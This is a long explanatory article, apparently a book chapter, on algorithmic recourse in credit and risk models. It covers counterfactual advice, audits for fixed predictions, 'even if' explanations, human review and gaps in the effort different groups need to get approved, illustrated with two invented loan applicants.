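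Budde and colleagues note that hard limits had only a minor to moderate effect on cost, but the averages cover only advice that works, so they exclude anyone the limits leave with no route to approval. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the average cost fell from 0.579 to 0.549 as fewer people got advice that worked. A lender that monitors only the cost of its advice could therefore miss the people for whom the advice doesn't work.

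On the Loan data, when the network ignored people's rankings of how hard features were to change, it recommended changing the hardest feature for 85.2 percent of them. With soft limits based on those rankings, and weights that rose evenly, this fell to 2.9 percent. The advice still worked 99.6 percent of the time, and its average cost rose only from 0.069 to 0.077. But the share of realistic results dropped from 88.6 to 53.2 percent, almost as low as when people could act on only two features. Budde and colleagues call the trade-offs from soft limits milder, which is true of success rates but hardly of realism in this case. The exhaustive search, which had to keep its results realistic, still recommended changing the hardest feature for 44.3 percent of people.

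The numbers also depend on how the lender turns a word like "hard" into a weight, a choice the lender would make for applicants without their knowledge. When simulated applicants scored features instead of ranking them, 71.3 percent of results were realistic with weights that rose steeply at first and then leveled off, compared with 50.0 percent with weights that rose slowly at first and then steeply.

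A lender that asks only for rankings can make a worse mistake. If Ana ranks income last because she cannot earn more, the software will treat a raise as unpleasant but possible, and may still recommend one. Budde and colleagues conclude that a lender has to ask applicants both which changes they would dislike and which they cannot make, and make the difference clear to them.

### How individual limits can reveal gaps between groups

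Individual limits also affect whether advice is equally useful to different groups. Budde and colleagues tested this on the Loan data, letting each person act on only two features. A "privileged" profile made people more likely to be able to change their income and savings, and a "non-privileged" profile made them more likely to be able to change only the loan's amount and duration. They also assigned each person a race at random, so that it had no connection with any other feature, and compared four situations:

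- Everyone could change all four features.
- People received one of the two profiles at random.
- 90 percent of white people and 5 percent of non-white people received the privileged profile.
- The top quarter of earners received the privileged profile.

In the first situation, women got advice that was harder to follow and less realistic than the advice men got. The gap grew when people received profiles at random, and grew further when the profile depended on income, which was related to gender in the data. When the profile depended on race, a racial gap appeared even though race affected nothing else in the file. Non-white women fared worst.

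Budde and colleagues built the racial difference into the simulation, so the result does not show how large such gaps are among real applicants. It does show that a lender could overlook one, because an audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have found no racial gap in the files or the lending model. To find the gap, an auditor would have to ask applicants what they can change and compare the answers across groups.

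### What the advice does to the rest of a person's life

Even when an applicant can follow the advice, doing so may not be in their interest. The third assumption Barocas and colleagues identify is that a lender can give advice without considering decisions elsewhere in the person's life. They describe someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance. A lender denies this person a loan and advises them to stay longer in their current job. Following the advice might well lead to a loan, but the person would have to go without the better insurance.

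Suppose another employer offers Ana her present salary and better insurance. If she stays, her score will reach 60 in three years. If she moves, her score will fall to 40, and she will need five years in the new job to reach 60. Staying would get her the loan two years earlier, but she would go without the better insurance for at least three years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on her health and what she needs the loan for, neither of which is in the lender's formula.

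The effects can also be good. A higher income would help Ana with much more than this loan, so she might sensibly pursue a raise even if waiting were easier.

If the lender offers Ana several options, she can weigh these effects herself, but only if she knows what else affects the decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that people who pursue their own goals may unknowingly change features that the explanation left out. An applicant told to raise her income and reduce her debt has no reason to think that changing jobs could hurt her application, and may not know that the lender considers length of employment.

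Ustun and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their flipsets and suggest two remedies. The lender can ask for more than the minimum, as a buffer against other changes, or list the features that must stay as they are. To protect Ana if she lost her two years in the job, the buffer would have to raise the income increase the lender asks for from $12,000 to $20,000, even if she had no plans to leave.

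The list is better for her because it requires no extra effort, but it reveals more of the model. For a model with hundreds of features, it would also be too long to read. A lender could shorten it by naming only the features that people are likely to change as a side effect of following the advice. Ana's letter would need one more sentence: "This assumes that you stay with your present employer, because changing jobs would lower your score."

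## Testing whether an applicant has any way to be approved

If a search for counterfactuals finds nothing that Ben could do, the lender can't tell whether he has no way to be approved or the software missed one. If the search does find a change, it may be one that nobody can make. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) proposed a separate test called recourse verification. It checks whether any change open to the person would lead to approval, without looking for the easiest change or writing advice.

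### Proving that Ben's denial is fixed

The test has four steps:

1. List the actionability constraints.
2. Build the reachable set, which is every combination of feature values they allow the person to attain.
3. Run the model on every combination in the set.
4. Answer "yes" if the model approves at least one combination and "no" if it denies them all. If the list is incomplete and contains no approval, answer "undecided".

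A "no" proves that the person has a fixed prediction.

Suppose Ben needs the loan within a year. His bankruptcy will stay on file. He can complete one more year in his job, pay off some or all of his debt, and raise his income by at most 10 percent. This is the best file he could have:

| | Now | Points | Best file within a year | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $66,000 | 66 | $72,600 | 72.6 |
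| Years in current job | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Debt | $10,000 | −10 | $0 | 0 |
| Bankruptcy on file | yes | −40 | yes | −40 |
| Score | | 24 | | 44.6 |

Ben would still be 15.4 points short, so he has no way to be approved. Ana could be approved, because she could reach 67 under the same constraints.

A finding that an applicant has no way to be approved holds only for the stated period and constraints. If Ben's income could grow by 10 percent every year, his best score would be 55.9 after two years and 67.8 after three, so he could be approved within three years but not within two. The exact limit on his income matters less, because he would need $88,000 to qualify within a year and any limit below a 33 percent raise gives the same answer.

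Testing one file was enough to settle Ben's case because more income, more time in the job and less debt always raise the score under this rule, so no other file within his reach can score higher. If he could get the raise only by changing jobs, he would still be rejected, because the change would reset his years in the job and make his best score even lower.

With a complex model, there may be no obviously best file. The borrower described earlier, for example, could have gone from approval back to denial by using less of their credit. Another applicant might be approved only in the middle of a feature's range, and a test of the two ends would miss this. The lender therefore has to run the model on every file in the set.

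These sets grow quickly. If Ben's income and debt can change in steps of $100, he has 67 possible incomes, 101 possible debts and 2 possible lengths of employment, which makes 13,534 files. Kothari and colleagues keep the work manageable by splitting the features into groups that can change independently. The software lists the possible values in each group separately (170 values in Ben's case) and then combines them. To build each list, it repeatedly finds the smallest permitted change it hasn't yet recorded, until none are left.

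The reachable set depends on the person and the constraints but not on the model, so a lender can build it once and use it to test many models. The lender can stop early if it finds an approval, and needs the full set only to show that the applicant has no way to be approved.

### Constraints that hold for everyone

The 10 percent limit on Ben's income is a guess about one person. Kothari and colleagues recommend auditing a model with constraints that nobody could dispute, and a lender can take most of these from the definitions of its features. Some concern a single feature, such as the rule that someone who has applied before can't become a first-time applicant. Others link several features, such as the rules that nobody can be both married and single and that someone without a job works zero hours a week.

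A real person faces all of the universal constraints and usually some personal ones too. Adding the personal constraints can turn a "yes" into a "no", but never a "no" into a "yes". Ben, for example, would get a "yes" without the limit on his income, because nothing in logic or law prevents him from earning $88,000. Kothari and colleagues therefore say that a lender should use an audit with only universal constraints to flag a harmful model, never to certify a safe one.

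### How an accurate model can shut people out

A lender can create fixed predictions without intending to. Kothari and colleagues give an invented example with 150 people and two yes-or-no features: whether the person has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Of the people for whom both are true, 27 failed to repay and 15 repaid. In each of the other three groups, 25 people repaid and between 10 and 12 did not. The most accurate rule denies only the first group. Its 42 members can't become younger or undo an earlier application, so the model will always deny them, including the 15 who would have repaid. US credit law restricts this use of age, but a lawful feature such as a bankruptcy can have the same effect.

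The lender may never discover its mistake, because it learns who repays only from the people it approves. Applicants with fixed predictions of denial can't get a loan, so they can't produce the evidence that would correct the model.

Limits on how far features can change matter as much as which features are unchangeable. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified linear version of models that predict from examples supplied with each request. It proves that a single changeable feature is enough to give everyone recourse if no feature has a limit, but that some people may have no recourse if every feature has a limit and at least one is unchangeable. Likewise, under the invented rule, anyone could in principle earn enough to outweigh a bankruptcy if income had no limit, but Ben can't with a limit of $72,600.

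The lender must judge how strict to make the limits. Dong and colleagues warn that loose limits let the test count unrealistic changes as a way to approval, while tight ones result in a premature finding that no way exists. In the models they study, the effective rule also changes with the examples, so a "yes" or "no" obtained with one set of examples may not hold with another.

Accuracy can also guarantee recourse. Suppose a lender's records contain 1,000 people who repaid, and 50 of them had files that Ana could reach. If a model wrongly denies fewer than 50 of the 1,000, it must approve at least one of those 50, and Ana can copy that person's file. In general, Kothari and colleagues prove that every model gives a person recourse if

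share of repayers the model wrongly denies < share of repayers whose files the person can reach

The lender can check this without running the model on Ana's reachable set. But the check helps only when the records contain enough people with files she could reach, and there may be very few people with files Ben could reach.

### The first measurements

Kothari and colleagues trained three types of model on each of the three public lending datasets introduced earlier (HELOC, German and Give Me Some Credit). They applied only constraints meant to hold for everyone and built the full reachable set for each person. Because they then knew exactly who had a way to be approved, they could also check two existing tools. Ustun and colleagues' method works only for weighted sums such as logistic regression, while DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals at once. The table gives percentages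 of the people each model denied.

| Dataset and model | Fixed predictions | Impossible advice, Ustun's method | Impossible advice, DiCE | DiCE found nothing, but a way existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.1% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 22.3% | – | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.3% | – | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German, logistic regression | 7.4% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
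| German, XGBoost | 7.1% | – | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| German, random forest | 28.6% | – | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 40.7% | 34.6% | 4.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 16.5% | – | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2% | – | 57.7% | 2.3% |

Between 0.2 and 31.3 percent of denials were fixed predictions, meaning that no change the applicant could make would lead to approval. The tools proposed impossible changes to between 2.2 and 57.7 percent of denied people.

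Both tools gave impossible advice because neither could fully enforce constraints that link features. HELOC, for instance, has three yes-or-no features that record whether someone uses at least 10, 20 and 50 percent of their credit card limit. A tool that treats these as separate could advise someone to get below 20 percent while staying at 50 percent or more. An employee might catch that contradiction, but contradictions in long lists of changes are hard to spot without software. About 27 percent of the people denied by the HELOC XGBoost model received DiCE advice that changed five or more features at once.

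Most of the impossible advice went to people who could have been approved. With logistic regression on the HELOC dataset, Ustun and colleagues' method correctly proposed no change for 14.1 percent of denied people, who had no way to be approved. It gave impossible advice to another 8.1 percent in the same position, and to 33.0 percent who could have been approved by some other change. A lender should therefore check each proposed change against the full constraints, even for people it knows could be approved.

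The same model shows how a tool with too few constraints can hide the problem. Kothari and colleagues first gave Ustun and colleagues' method only the features that could change and the values each could take. It proposed a change to 99.9 percent of denied people, and for 95.5 percent the change was impossible. When they also specified the direction in which each feature could move, the share with a proposal fell to 85.9 percent. (The paper's main text puts this figure at about 99 percent, which doesn't match its detailed results.) A lender using the simplest constraints would have concluded that almost everyone had recourse, when 22.2 percent had none.

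DiCE's failures were easier to notice but hard to interpret. It found no way to be approved for 42.7 percent of the people denied by the HELOC XGBoost model, and its error message suggested trying different settings. Better settings might have found a way for about half of them, but the other half had fixed predictions that no settings could have changed. Kothari and colleagues consider this kind of failure less harmful than impossible advice because nobody acts on it.

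### Why the rate belongs to the model

The fixed-prediction rate depends on the model as well as the dataset. On HELOC, the random forest and XGBoost models were almost equally accurate, but the random forest's rate was 9 percentage points higher. Models that performed equally well also differed drastically in which people had fixed predictions.

The share of denials that are fixed can differ even between models of the same type. Kothari and colleagues found that 22.3 percent of XGBoost's denials on HELOC were fixed, whereas Cheon and colleagues found 53.1 percent in their later study of feature responsiveness scores. The two studies report identical rates for logistic regression and random forests, so the difference very probably comes from how they trained XGBoost. In the earlier study, XGBoost had almost the same accuracy and share of fixed predictions on HELOC as logistic regression.

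A lender therefore can't look up a typical rate for its kind of model. It has to test the model it intends to use, and test it again whenever it retrains it.

### Finding whole groups with no way to approval

An audit of past applicants covers only the combinations of features those applicants had. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) test whole regions of possible applicants at once. They call a region "confined" if everyone in it has a fixed prediction and "responsive" if everyone in it has recourse. A region can also be neither.

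Take everyone with a bankruptcy, an income of up to $76,000 and up to three years in their job, whatever their debt. Under Ben's one-year constraints, their incomes can rise to at most $83,600, their time in the job to four years, and their debts can fall no lower than zero. Their score after a year is therefore at most

83.6 + 4 × 4 − 0 − 40 = 59.6

This is below 60, so the region is confined. The calculation covers Ben and everyone else in the region, including people who have never applied.

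Lawless and colleagues automate this kind of proof. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. Here, adding the limit on income to four times the limit on years shows that the score is at most 59.6, which contradicts the requirement that it be at least 60. Their software, ReVer, searches for the largest region for which such a proof exists. It can then exclude that region and search for the next. Whole-number features would normally make this much slower, but Lawless and colleagues prove that under many common constraints the software can treat these features as continuous and still get the right answer.

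They compared ReVer with a person-by-person audit, using logistic regression models trained on half of each dataset. Each region was a group of people with the same unchangeable features, such as age and history of late payment. On HELOC, the person-by-person audit found no fixed predictions in 91.6 percent of 155 groups, but everyone had recourse in only 54.2 percent, so it wrongly cleared 37.4 percent. On Give Me Some Credit, it wrongly cleared 12.0 percent of 715 groups. ReVer proved that nobody had any way to be approved in 18.3 percent of those groups.

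Most of the people the audit missed were hypothetical. Lawless and colleagues checked the half of the data they had held back and found that 1.9 percent of all groups on HELOC and 3.1 percent on Give Me Some Credit had been wrongly cleared and contained real people with fixed predictions. A lender with many more applicants than these datasets contain would meet more such people. Checking with ReVer as well took less than five seconds per group on average, but ReVer works only for linear models.

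### The Pennsylvania sentencing tool

Because ReVer needs only the rule and the constraints, an outsider can audit a published rule without any data. Lawless and colleagues audited Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument this way. The instrument adds up points from 37 features to predict whether an offender will reoffend. An offender with fewer than 5 points counts as low risk.

They held age and gender fixed and let everything else vary, including the person's convictions. This tested whether the tool would rate a person as low risk if their criminal history were as favorable as possible. The changes were not advice, since nobody can erase a conviction. The tool would never give a low-risk rating to two groups defined only by age and gender. Lawless and colleagues give men aged 21 to 25 as an example of a confined region. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness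 Verification*, cite the same work as showing that the tool predicts every man under 21 will reoffend, whatever his record. They add that the problem went unnoticed even though the score was simple enough for many experts to scrutinize and third parties had audited it periodically.

This is strong evidence that a rule can be public without anyone noticing whom it shuts out. It doesn't settle whether the tool should use age and gender, a question Lawless and colleagues leave to those responsible for sentencing.

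### Sampling when the list is too long

If income can take any value, a lender can't list every file a person could reach. It also can't list definite results when the side effects of a change are uncertain. *Responsiveness Verification* deals with both cases by drawing files at random from the reachable set. It estimates the person's responsiveness, meaning the share of those files that the model would approve. (The feature responsiveness scores described earlier do this for one feature at a time.)

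A single approval proves that a way exists. If every file in the sample leads to a denial, the lender can draw a weaker conclusion, and a short calculation shows how many files it needs:

1. Suppose the model would approve at least a share τ (tau) of the reachable files.
2. The chance that one random file leads to a denial is then at most 1 − τ, and the chance that n of them all do is at most (1 − τ)ⁿ.
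3. The lender wants this chance to be smaller than some tolerated risk of error α (alpha), so it needs (1 − τ)ⁿ < α.
4. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − τ) < log α. Since log(1 − τ) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n > log α ÷ log(1 − τ)

If both α and τ are 0.01, the result is 458.2, so the lender needs 459 files. If all 459 are denied, the lender can say that fewer than 1 percent of the person's possible files would be approved, with at most a 1 percent risk of being wrong.

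Finding no approvals in a random sample doesn't prove that the person has no way to be approved. Suppose Ben could earn up to $90,000. He could then qualify with an income of $88,000, no debt and three years in his job. But if the software drew his income, debt and years at random, with every permitted value equally likely, only about 0.4 percent of the files would reach the approval score of 60. A sample of 459 would miss all of them about 15 percent of the time. The lender would be correct to report that fewer than 1 percent of his files would be approved, but wrong to tell him that nothing could work. For a simple rule like this one, checking his best possible file is faster and more reliable.

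*Responsiveness Verification* tested sampling on an XGBoost model for the German data, where the reachable files were few enough to list in full, so the right answers were known. It aimed to identify people for whom less than 10 percent of reachable files would be approved. With a tolerated risk of 5 percent, this requires sampling at least 29 files per person. With 30 files per person, the test found 88.0 percent of these people and raised false alarms in 0.1 percent of cases. The people it missed must have had some way to be approved, because all 30 files are denied when no reachable file would be approved.

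### Tracing the cause of a fixed prediction

A second experiment covered 29,400 people released from prison in New York State. The models used 14 features to predict whether each person would be arrested again within three years. The possible changes included clearing the person's criminal history, as in the Pennsylvania audit, and taking part in treatment or education programs. Age, sex, drug abuse and time served could not change. Here, a prediction counted as fixed if the test showed that less than 1 percent of the reachable files would change it.

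The paper reports that 17.3 percent of the people who were predicted to be arrested again had fixed predictions. The actual share was probably higher, because the paper also gives the number of people with fixed predictions as 5,084, which is 17.3 percent of all 29,400 people.

To find what kept the predictions fixed, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues relaxed one constraint at a time and measured how much more often the prediction changed. Letting age at release or the record of drug abuse vary had the largest effect, so these features were mainly responsible. The same method works for Ben. He would qualify at once if the bankruptcy could disappear, but letting his debt change more freely would not help, because the test already allowed him to pay it all off.

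The method can also handle disagreement about the constraints. If one employee thinks Ben could get a 5 percent raise and another thinks 20 percent, the lender can run the test with each figure. Ben can't be approved under either assumption, so the employees don't need to settle the question. If the results differed, the lender would know which assumption it had to investigate.

### How much depends on the constraints

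Researchers often describe these rates as lower bounds because real people face limits beyond those that apply to everyone. Some of the assumptions were very generous. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Kothari and colleagues let anyone raise their income to $10,000 a month or more, but 15.6 percent of the people denied by logistic regression had no way to be approved. An audit that used realistic limits on income would presumably have found more such people.

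The rate of fixed predictions is a lower bound only if everyone actually faces the constraints behind it. For the German data, Kothari and colleagues treated the size and duration of the loan as unchangeable, along with the applicant's type of job and housing. Some applicants could ask for a smaller loan or find more skilled work. Holding the loan fixed is defensible when testing whether people can get the loan they asked for, but the constraints on jobs and housing are open to dispute. Without those two constraints, some of the fixed predictions in the German results might disappear.

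Li and colleagues prove that even a careful answer can be ambiguous when nobody knows which of two related features affects the other. Suppose the mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are related can change only their savings, and the model looks only at debt. Extra savings may bring approval if they reduce debt, but will leave the prediction unchanged if debt is what prevents saving. Unless we know which is true, we can't tell whether the applicant has a way to be approved, and running the model on more files won't help.

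It is also unclear how common fixed predictions are among real loan applicants, because none of these studies tested a model that a lender was using. The lending datasets record whether people repaid, so they cover people who had received credit. The "denials" are predictions by the researchers' own models. People whom lenders turned away might have fixed predictions more or less often.

When eligibility rules are published, a researcher can test them directly. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, turned three sets of US benefit rules into programs, with some simplification, and checked every combination of facts. Many applicants would fail for more than one reason. With the unchangeable facts held fixed, the share of these multiple-reason denials that the applicant could not reverse was 45 percent for food assistance (SNAP), 70 percent for federal student aid and 86 percent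 for public housing. These figures weight every combination of facts equally, however rare it is among real applicants, so an agency can't use them to work out how many of the people it turns away have no way to qualify.

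## What to do for applicants who cannot change the result

A lender that has tested every change Ben could make within a year and found that none would get him the loan still has to write to him. The letter that is easiest to generate could mislead him. Barocas and colleagues warn that a search favoring features that are easy to change can hide that the decision depended largely on something the applicant could never change, such as race, and lead them to believe the outcome was under their control.

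A counterfactual explanation can completely conceal discrimination. Suppose another lender uses the invented rule but also takes 12 points off for applicants of one race. One of these applicants earns $62,000 and otherwise has the same file as Ana. The penalty lowers her score from 60 to 48, so her letter reads "Had you earned $12,000 more, we would have approved your loan." Ana gets the same sentence, and it is true in both cases. Ana's lender applied a lawful rule and the other lender broke the law, but neither applicant could tell from her letter which kind of lender she had. Barocas and colleagues find this particularly worrying because the law that makes US lenders give reasons is a law against discrimination.

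### Two letters to Ben

Ben's lender could write, "Had you earned $36,000 more, we would have approved your loan." Ben would naturally conclude that his pay was the problem, although he earns $16,000 more than Ana. He might spend a year working toward a promotion, get a 10 percent raise, apply again and be rejected. He would probably blame himself for not earning enough, and he would have had no reason to check whether the bankruptcy entry was correct.

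The lender could instead tell Ben, "We denied your application because of the bankruptcy on your file. Without it, we would have approved your loan." Ben would learn that his income, job and debt were good enough, and he could check the bankruptcy entry for errors or object to the rule. He still wouldn't know whether he could do anything about the denial this year.

A US lender would also have to name the bankruptcy, but it could do that by ticking "Bankruptcy" on a checklist and then add a long paragraph about income. Ben might well pay more attention to the paragraph.

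The concealment would matter even if applicants didn't blame themselves, since the two identical letters hide the difference between the lenders either way.

### Saying what decided the case and when it will stop counting

The second letter would be more useful if the lender also told Ben how far he is from approval. It could write, "To qualify within a year, you would need to earn $88,000, pay off your debt and stay with your present employer." This is better than "There is nothing you can do within a year", which relies on the lender's guess that his income can rise by at most 10 percent. Ben knows better than the lender whether he can meet those conditions. If the lender automatically denies everyone with a bankruptcy, it should tell him so, because then no income would be enough.

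This kind of honesty reveals part of the lender's model and may discourage Ben from applying to other lenders who would accept him. The letter should therefore make clear that this is one lender's rule.

Ben would also benefit from knowing when his bankruptcy will stop counting. Suppose it is seven years old and will leave his credit report in three years. If he stays in his job and nothing else changes, his score will then be 76 and he will qualify easily. But if he moves to another employer just before he applies, even at the same salary, his score will be 56 and he won't qualify. The lender should tell him the date and warn him that changing jobs just before he applies could disqualify him. The date won't help if the lender asks applicants about bankruptcies that are no longer on their credit reports and counts those too.

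Some disqualifying features are permanent. In a hypothetical example from Cheon and colleagues, a model approves people under 60 who have at least $60,000 in savings and denies everyone aged 60 or over. An older applicant cannot change the result by saving more or by waiting. An honest lender would have to tell them in its letter that the model will always deny them. A lender that would be embarrassed to send that letter has good reason to review the model.

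### "Even if" explanations

A semi-factual explanation describes a change that would not have reversed the decision. Ben's might be "Even if you had earned $100,000, we would have denied your application, because of the bankruptcy on your file." At that income, his score would have been 58. The explanation corrects the impression the $36,000 letter might give him that his income was the problem.

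The search for a semi-factual is almost the reverse of the usual one. The software looks for the largest change to one feature that leaves the decision the same, while keeping the other features close to their real values and the whole file realistic. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, argue that the result is incomplete if it leaves out why such a large change makes no difference. Their method moves from the real file to the changed one in small steps and uses SHAP to track how much each feature contributes to keeping the decision the same. The changed feature usually contributes less and less while another contributes more, and the explanation names the one whose contribution grows most. (This wouldn't work on the scores from the invented rule, where a bankruptcy costs 40 points at any income, but there the lender can see the reason directly.)

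In a test of this idea, 15 people recruited online each read 32 loan scenarios, half of them rejections. For each scenario, they saw two "even if" explanations, one with the additional feature and one without, and chose the one that would be more useful to the customer. They chose the one with the additional feature 80 percent of the time for rejected loans and 69 percent of the time for accepted loans. In a second study, another 15 people compared explanations that the method rated as good or bad, neither of which named the additional feature. For rejected loans, they preferred those rated good 81 percent of the time.

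This is fair evidence that a lender using an "even if" sentence should include the reason, but weak evidence for using such sentences at all, because every option was an "even if" explanation. The participants were also judging what would help somebody else. The 240 choices about rejected loans in the first study came from only 15 people, and each person's choices were probably similar.

Aryal and Keane also describe earlier studies in which psychologists found that thinking "even if" weakens people's belief that a particular factor caused an outcome, and reduces their regret. Another study found that it can dissuade people from acting. These effects would help Ben, who would otherwise waste effort on something that can't work, but they could harm Ana. A lender could truthfully tell her, "Even if you had paid off all your debt, we would have denied your application," and she might give up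 when a raise would have been enough. A lender that didn't want her business could use such sentences to put her off. In earlier user studies by Kenny and Huang, people found counterfactuals more useful for bad outcomes and semi-factuals more useful for good ones. "Even if" explanations are therefore best kept for people like Ben, after a full test has found no way for them to be approved.

### Correcting the record and asking a person to decide

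Ben can solve his problem by getting the bankruptcy removed if it isn't his, but if it is, he needs someone to reconsider how much it should count. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, draws this distinction in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed in October 2026 on draft rules for Colorado's law on automated decisions. Thornhill separates correcting inaccurate data from questioning an institution's reliance on a score. In the comment's example, an employer that requires twelve months of relevant experience rejects an applicant whose record shows four. The applicant might dispute the four-month figure, how the employer applied the requirement, or what it inferred from the figure.

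Thornhill also asks for reviewers with the authority to change the decision and for records of what they considered. Colorado has not adopted these proposals. Authority matters in Ben's case because a reviewer who can only check the arithmetic will always get 24, while one who can approve the loan might consider that an illness caused the bankruptcy and that Ben has paid every bill since.

Human review is expensive, and a reviewer with discretion may favor some applicants for bad reasons, so the lender needs records to check for this. It also helps only the people who ask for it, while everyone else with a bankruptcy faces the same rule. But if reviewers approve some applicants whom the model would always deny, the lender can learn how many of them repay.

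### Withholding advice and alerting those responsible for the model

Cheon and colleagues propose withholding explanations from people whose predictions are fixed and alerting developers or regulators. This would prevent the harm in the $36,000 letter and inform the people who can solve the problem. Cheon and colleagues also call for a separate kind of notice for these applicants.

Withholding everything would be a mistake, even where the law allows it. Ben would lose the information he needs to find an error or object to the rule. He also couldn't tell whether approval was impossible or required several changes at once. Cheon and colleagues' method lists no features whenever no single change would be enough, but with logistic regression on the HELOC data, most people who got an empty list could still get approved by changing several features together. If everyone with an empty list received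 the same blank letter, many would give up unnecessarily. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning people who need several changes not to assume that they can treat features separately.

A lender should still give these applicants the reasons for its decision, and withhold only advice that can't work. An alert that an applicant cannot change the result helps that applicant only if the developer or regulator acts on it.

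### Changing the model

A lender can often give people a way to be approved without approving them immediately. Kothari and colleagues point out that a model only has to approve some file that the person can reach, rather than the one they have now. Suppose the lender replaced the 40-point bankruptcy penalty with 4 points for each year the entry has left on the credit report. Ben's entry has three years left:

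| Rule | Ben's score now | Best score within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points off for any bankruptcy | 24 | 44.6 |
| 4 points off for each remaining year | 52 | 76.6 |
| No bankruptcy term | 64 | 84.6 |

Under the second rule, the lender would still deny Ben today, but he could qualify by paying off his debt, which would raise his score to 62. He would be in much the same position as Ana. Someone who went bankrupt last month would still lose 40 points. Ustun and colleagues' proposal to record only recent defaults works in a similar way.

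Dropping a feature altogether is simpler but can make the model less accurate. In Kothari and colleagues' example of 150 people, the most accurate rule denies the 42 who are at least 60 and have applied before. If the lender drops either feature, the most accurate rule approves everyone. Of those 42, the 15 who would repay can now get loans, but so can the 27 who would not. Wrong decisions rise from 48 to 60, and the share of loans that go unpaid rises from 31 to 40 percent.

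The lender can sometimes avoid this cost by choosing another model that is about as accurate but has fewer fixed predictions. On the HELOC dataset, Kothari and colleagues could do this by using XGBoost instead of the random forest. They suggest choosing between such models by their rate of fixed predictions, or including the rate when tuning a model's settings.

A low rate of applicants who cannot change the result can be misleading if a lender pursues it for its own sake. In an audit that applies only universal constraints, a model can pass by approving files that hardly anyone could reach in practice, such as one with an income of $1 million. The lender should also check who loses out when it changes models, because the new model may shut out different people.

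These are still the most promising responses because only they change the result for everyone in Ben's position. The others mostly help people understand or challenge a denial, or avoid wasting effort on it.

### Whether a fixed prediction is itself a wrong

The case for changing the model is stronger if it is wrong to leave people with no way to be approved. Kothari and colleagues think it can be wrong, on the grounds of equality of opportunity, for example in hiring, and universal access to goods such as basic health insurance. They argue that society should protect access in some areas, even when that has drawbacks, because of the kind of society we want.

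A lender can reply that a past bankruptcy may predict default, and that it isn't the lender's fault that nobody can undo one. In the example above, 64 percent of the group the model always denies failed to repay, compared with 31 percent of everyone else. Approving everyone in that group would harm the lender and many of the borrowers. Of the 42 people in the group, 15 would have repaid, but any imperfect rule turns away some good borrowers, including some with low incomes.

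Someone denied for a low income can try to earn more and leave the group that the lender considers risky, but the 15 people in the example can't leave theirs, however reliable they are. The lender therefore keeps denying them because of what others in their group did. This gives them a stronger complaint than Ana has, but it doesn't mean the lender owes them a loan.

The lender might also argue that a model is hard to game if nobody can influence its decisions. Kothari and colleagues accept this for content moderation, where a spammer shouldn't be able to get a post approved by changing a few irrelevant details. In lending, an applicant could hide debt by borrowing from a relative, but can't easily hide a bankruptcy. This is a good reason to rely less on features that people can fake, but it doesn't justify leaving applicants no honest way to qualify. The lender can use Kothari and colleagues'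 test to address both concerns, running it once to check that some honest change leads to approval and again to check that no deceptive change does.

The lender's claim about risk also gets harder to check over time, because the lender never sees whether the people it excludes would repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose conditions improved and 30 of the 42 would now repay. A lender that kept denying all of them would never find out, and its old data would still support the rule. Kothari and colleagues connect this problem with the 26 million "credit invisibles" in the United States, who have no credit record and whose creditworthiness is unknown. Lacking a record is related to having a fixed prediction, but it is not the same problem. A lender could test its rule by approving a few people it would otherwise always deny, though it would have to accept some losses.

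It is therefore not always wrong to refuse an applicant who cannot change the result. Three more years without a loan is a serious setback for Ben, but it may be justified if people with his record default much more often. A refusal is much harder to justify when the feature is permanent, when an equally accurate model would have left more people a way to qualify, or when the lender has no recent evidence about the people it excludes.

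### Who has to do the most to get approved

Among applicants who can get approved, some may have to change much more than others. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of men and 60 percent of women, but the men it denies are typically 12 points short, like Ana, and the women 36 points short, like Ben. The denied women would have to raise their incomes by three times as much as the denied men, but comparing approval rates would not show this difference.

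In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) looked for what they call "masked inequality" in mortgage data, where one group needs more effort to get approved even though the model meets standard fairness criteria. These criteria compare measures such as approval rates and error rates. The paper defines an applicant's effort as the smallest feasible change that would lead to approval, with changes to different features weighted differently. On average, rejected women needed more effort than rejected men even when the model met the standard criteria.

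They then trained the model with a penalty for the effort gap. When they treated features as independent, the penalty cut the gap by more than half, with modest changes in the model's predictions and broadly stable losses on loans. When they used a causal model in which changing one feature affects others, the penalty cut the gap by more than 90 percent, but predictions changed more and expected losses rose. The lender's risk-adjusted return on capital fell in both cases but stayed positive.

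A smaller gap is not always an improvement, since it could also close because the group with less to do now has to do more. The result also depends on the weights, which measure real effort only if the researchers judged correctly how hard each change is. As long as an applicant can change at least one relevant feature without limit, their measured effort is finite. Ben would then count as someone who needs a lot of effort to change the result, when in practice he cannot change it. A lender needs to compare the share of fixed predictions in each group as well as the average effort.

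Fang and colleagues drew on earlier research showing that some groups can find it harder than others to adapt to the same rule, and on methods for training models to equalize recourse. Budde and colleagues' simulations also produced gaps between groups when some could change fewer features. Fang and colleagues suggest that applicants might challenge such a gap under Regulation B's effects test, but the CFPB's 2026 amendments removed that test, so US lenders have less legal reason to look for these gaps than the paper implies.

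### A score that patients could not and should not have to change

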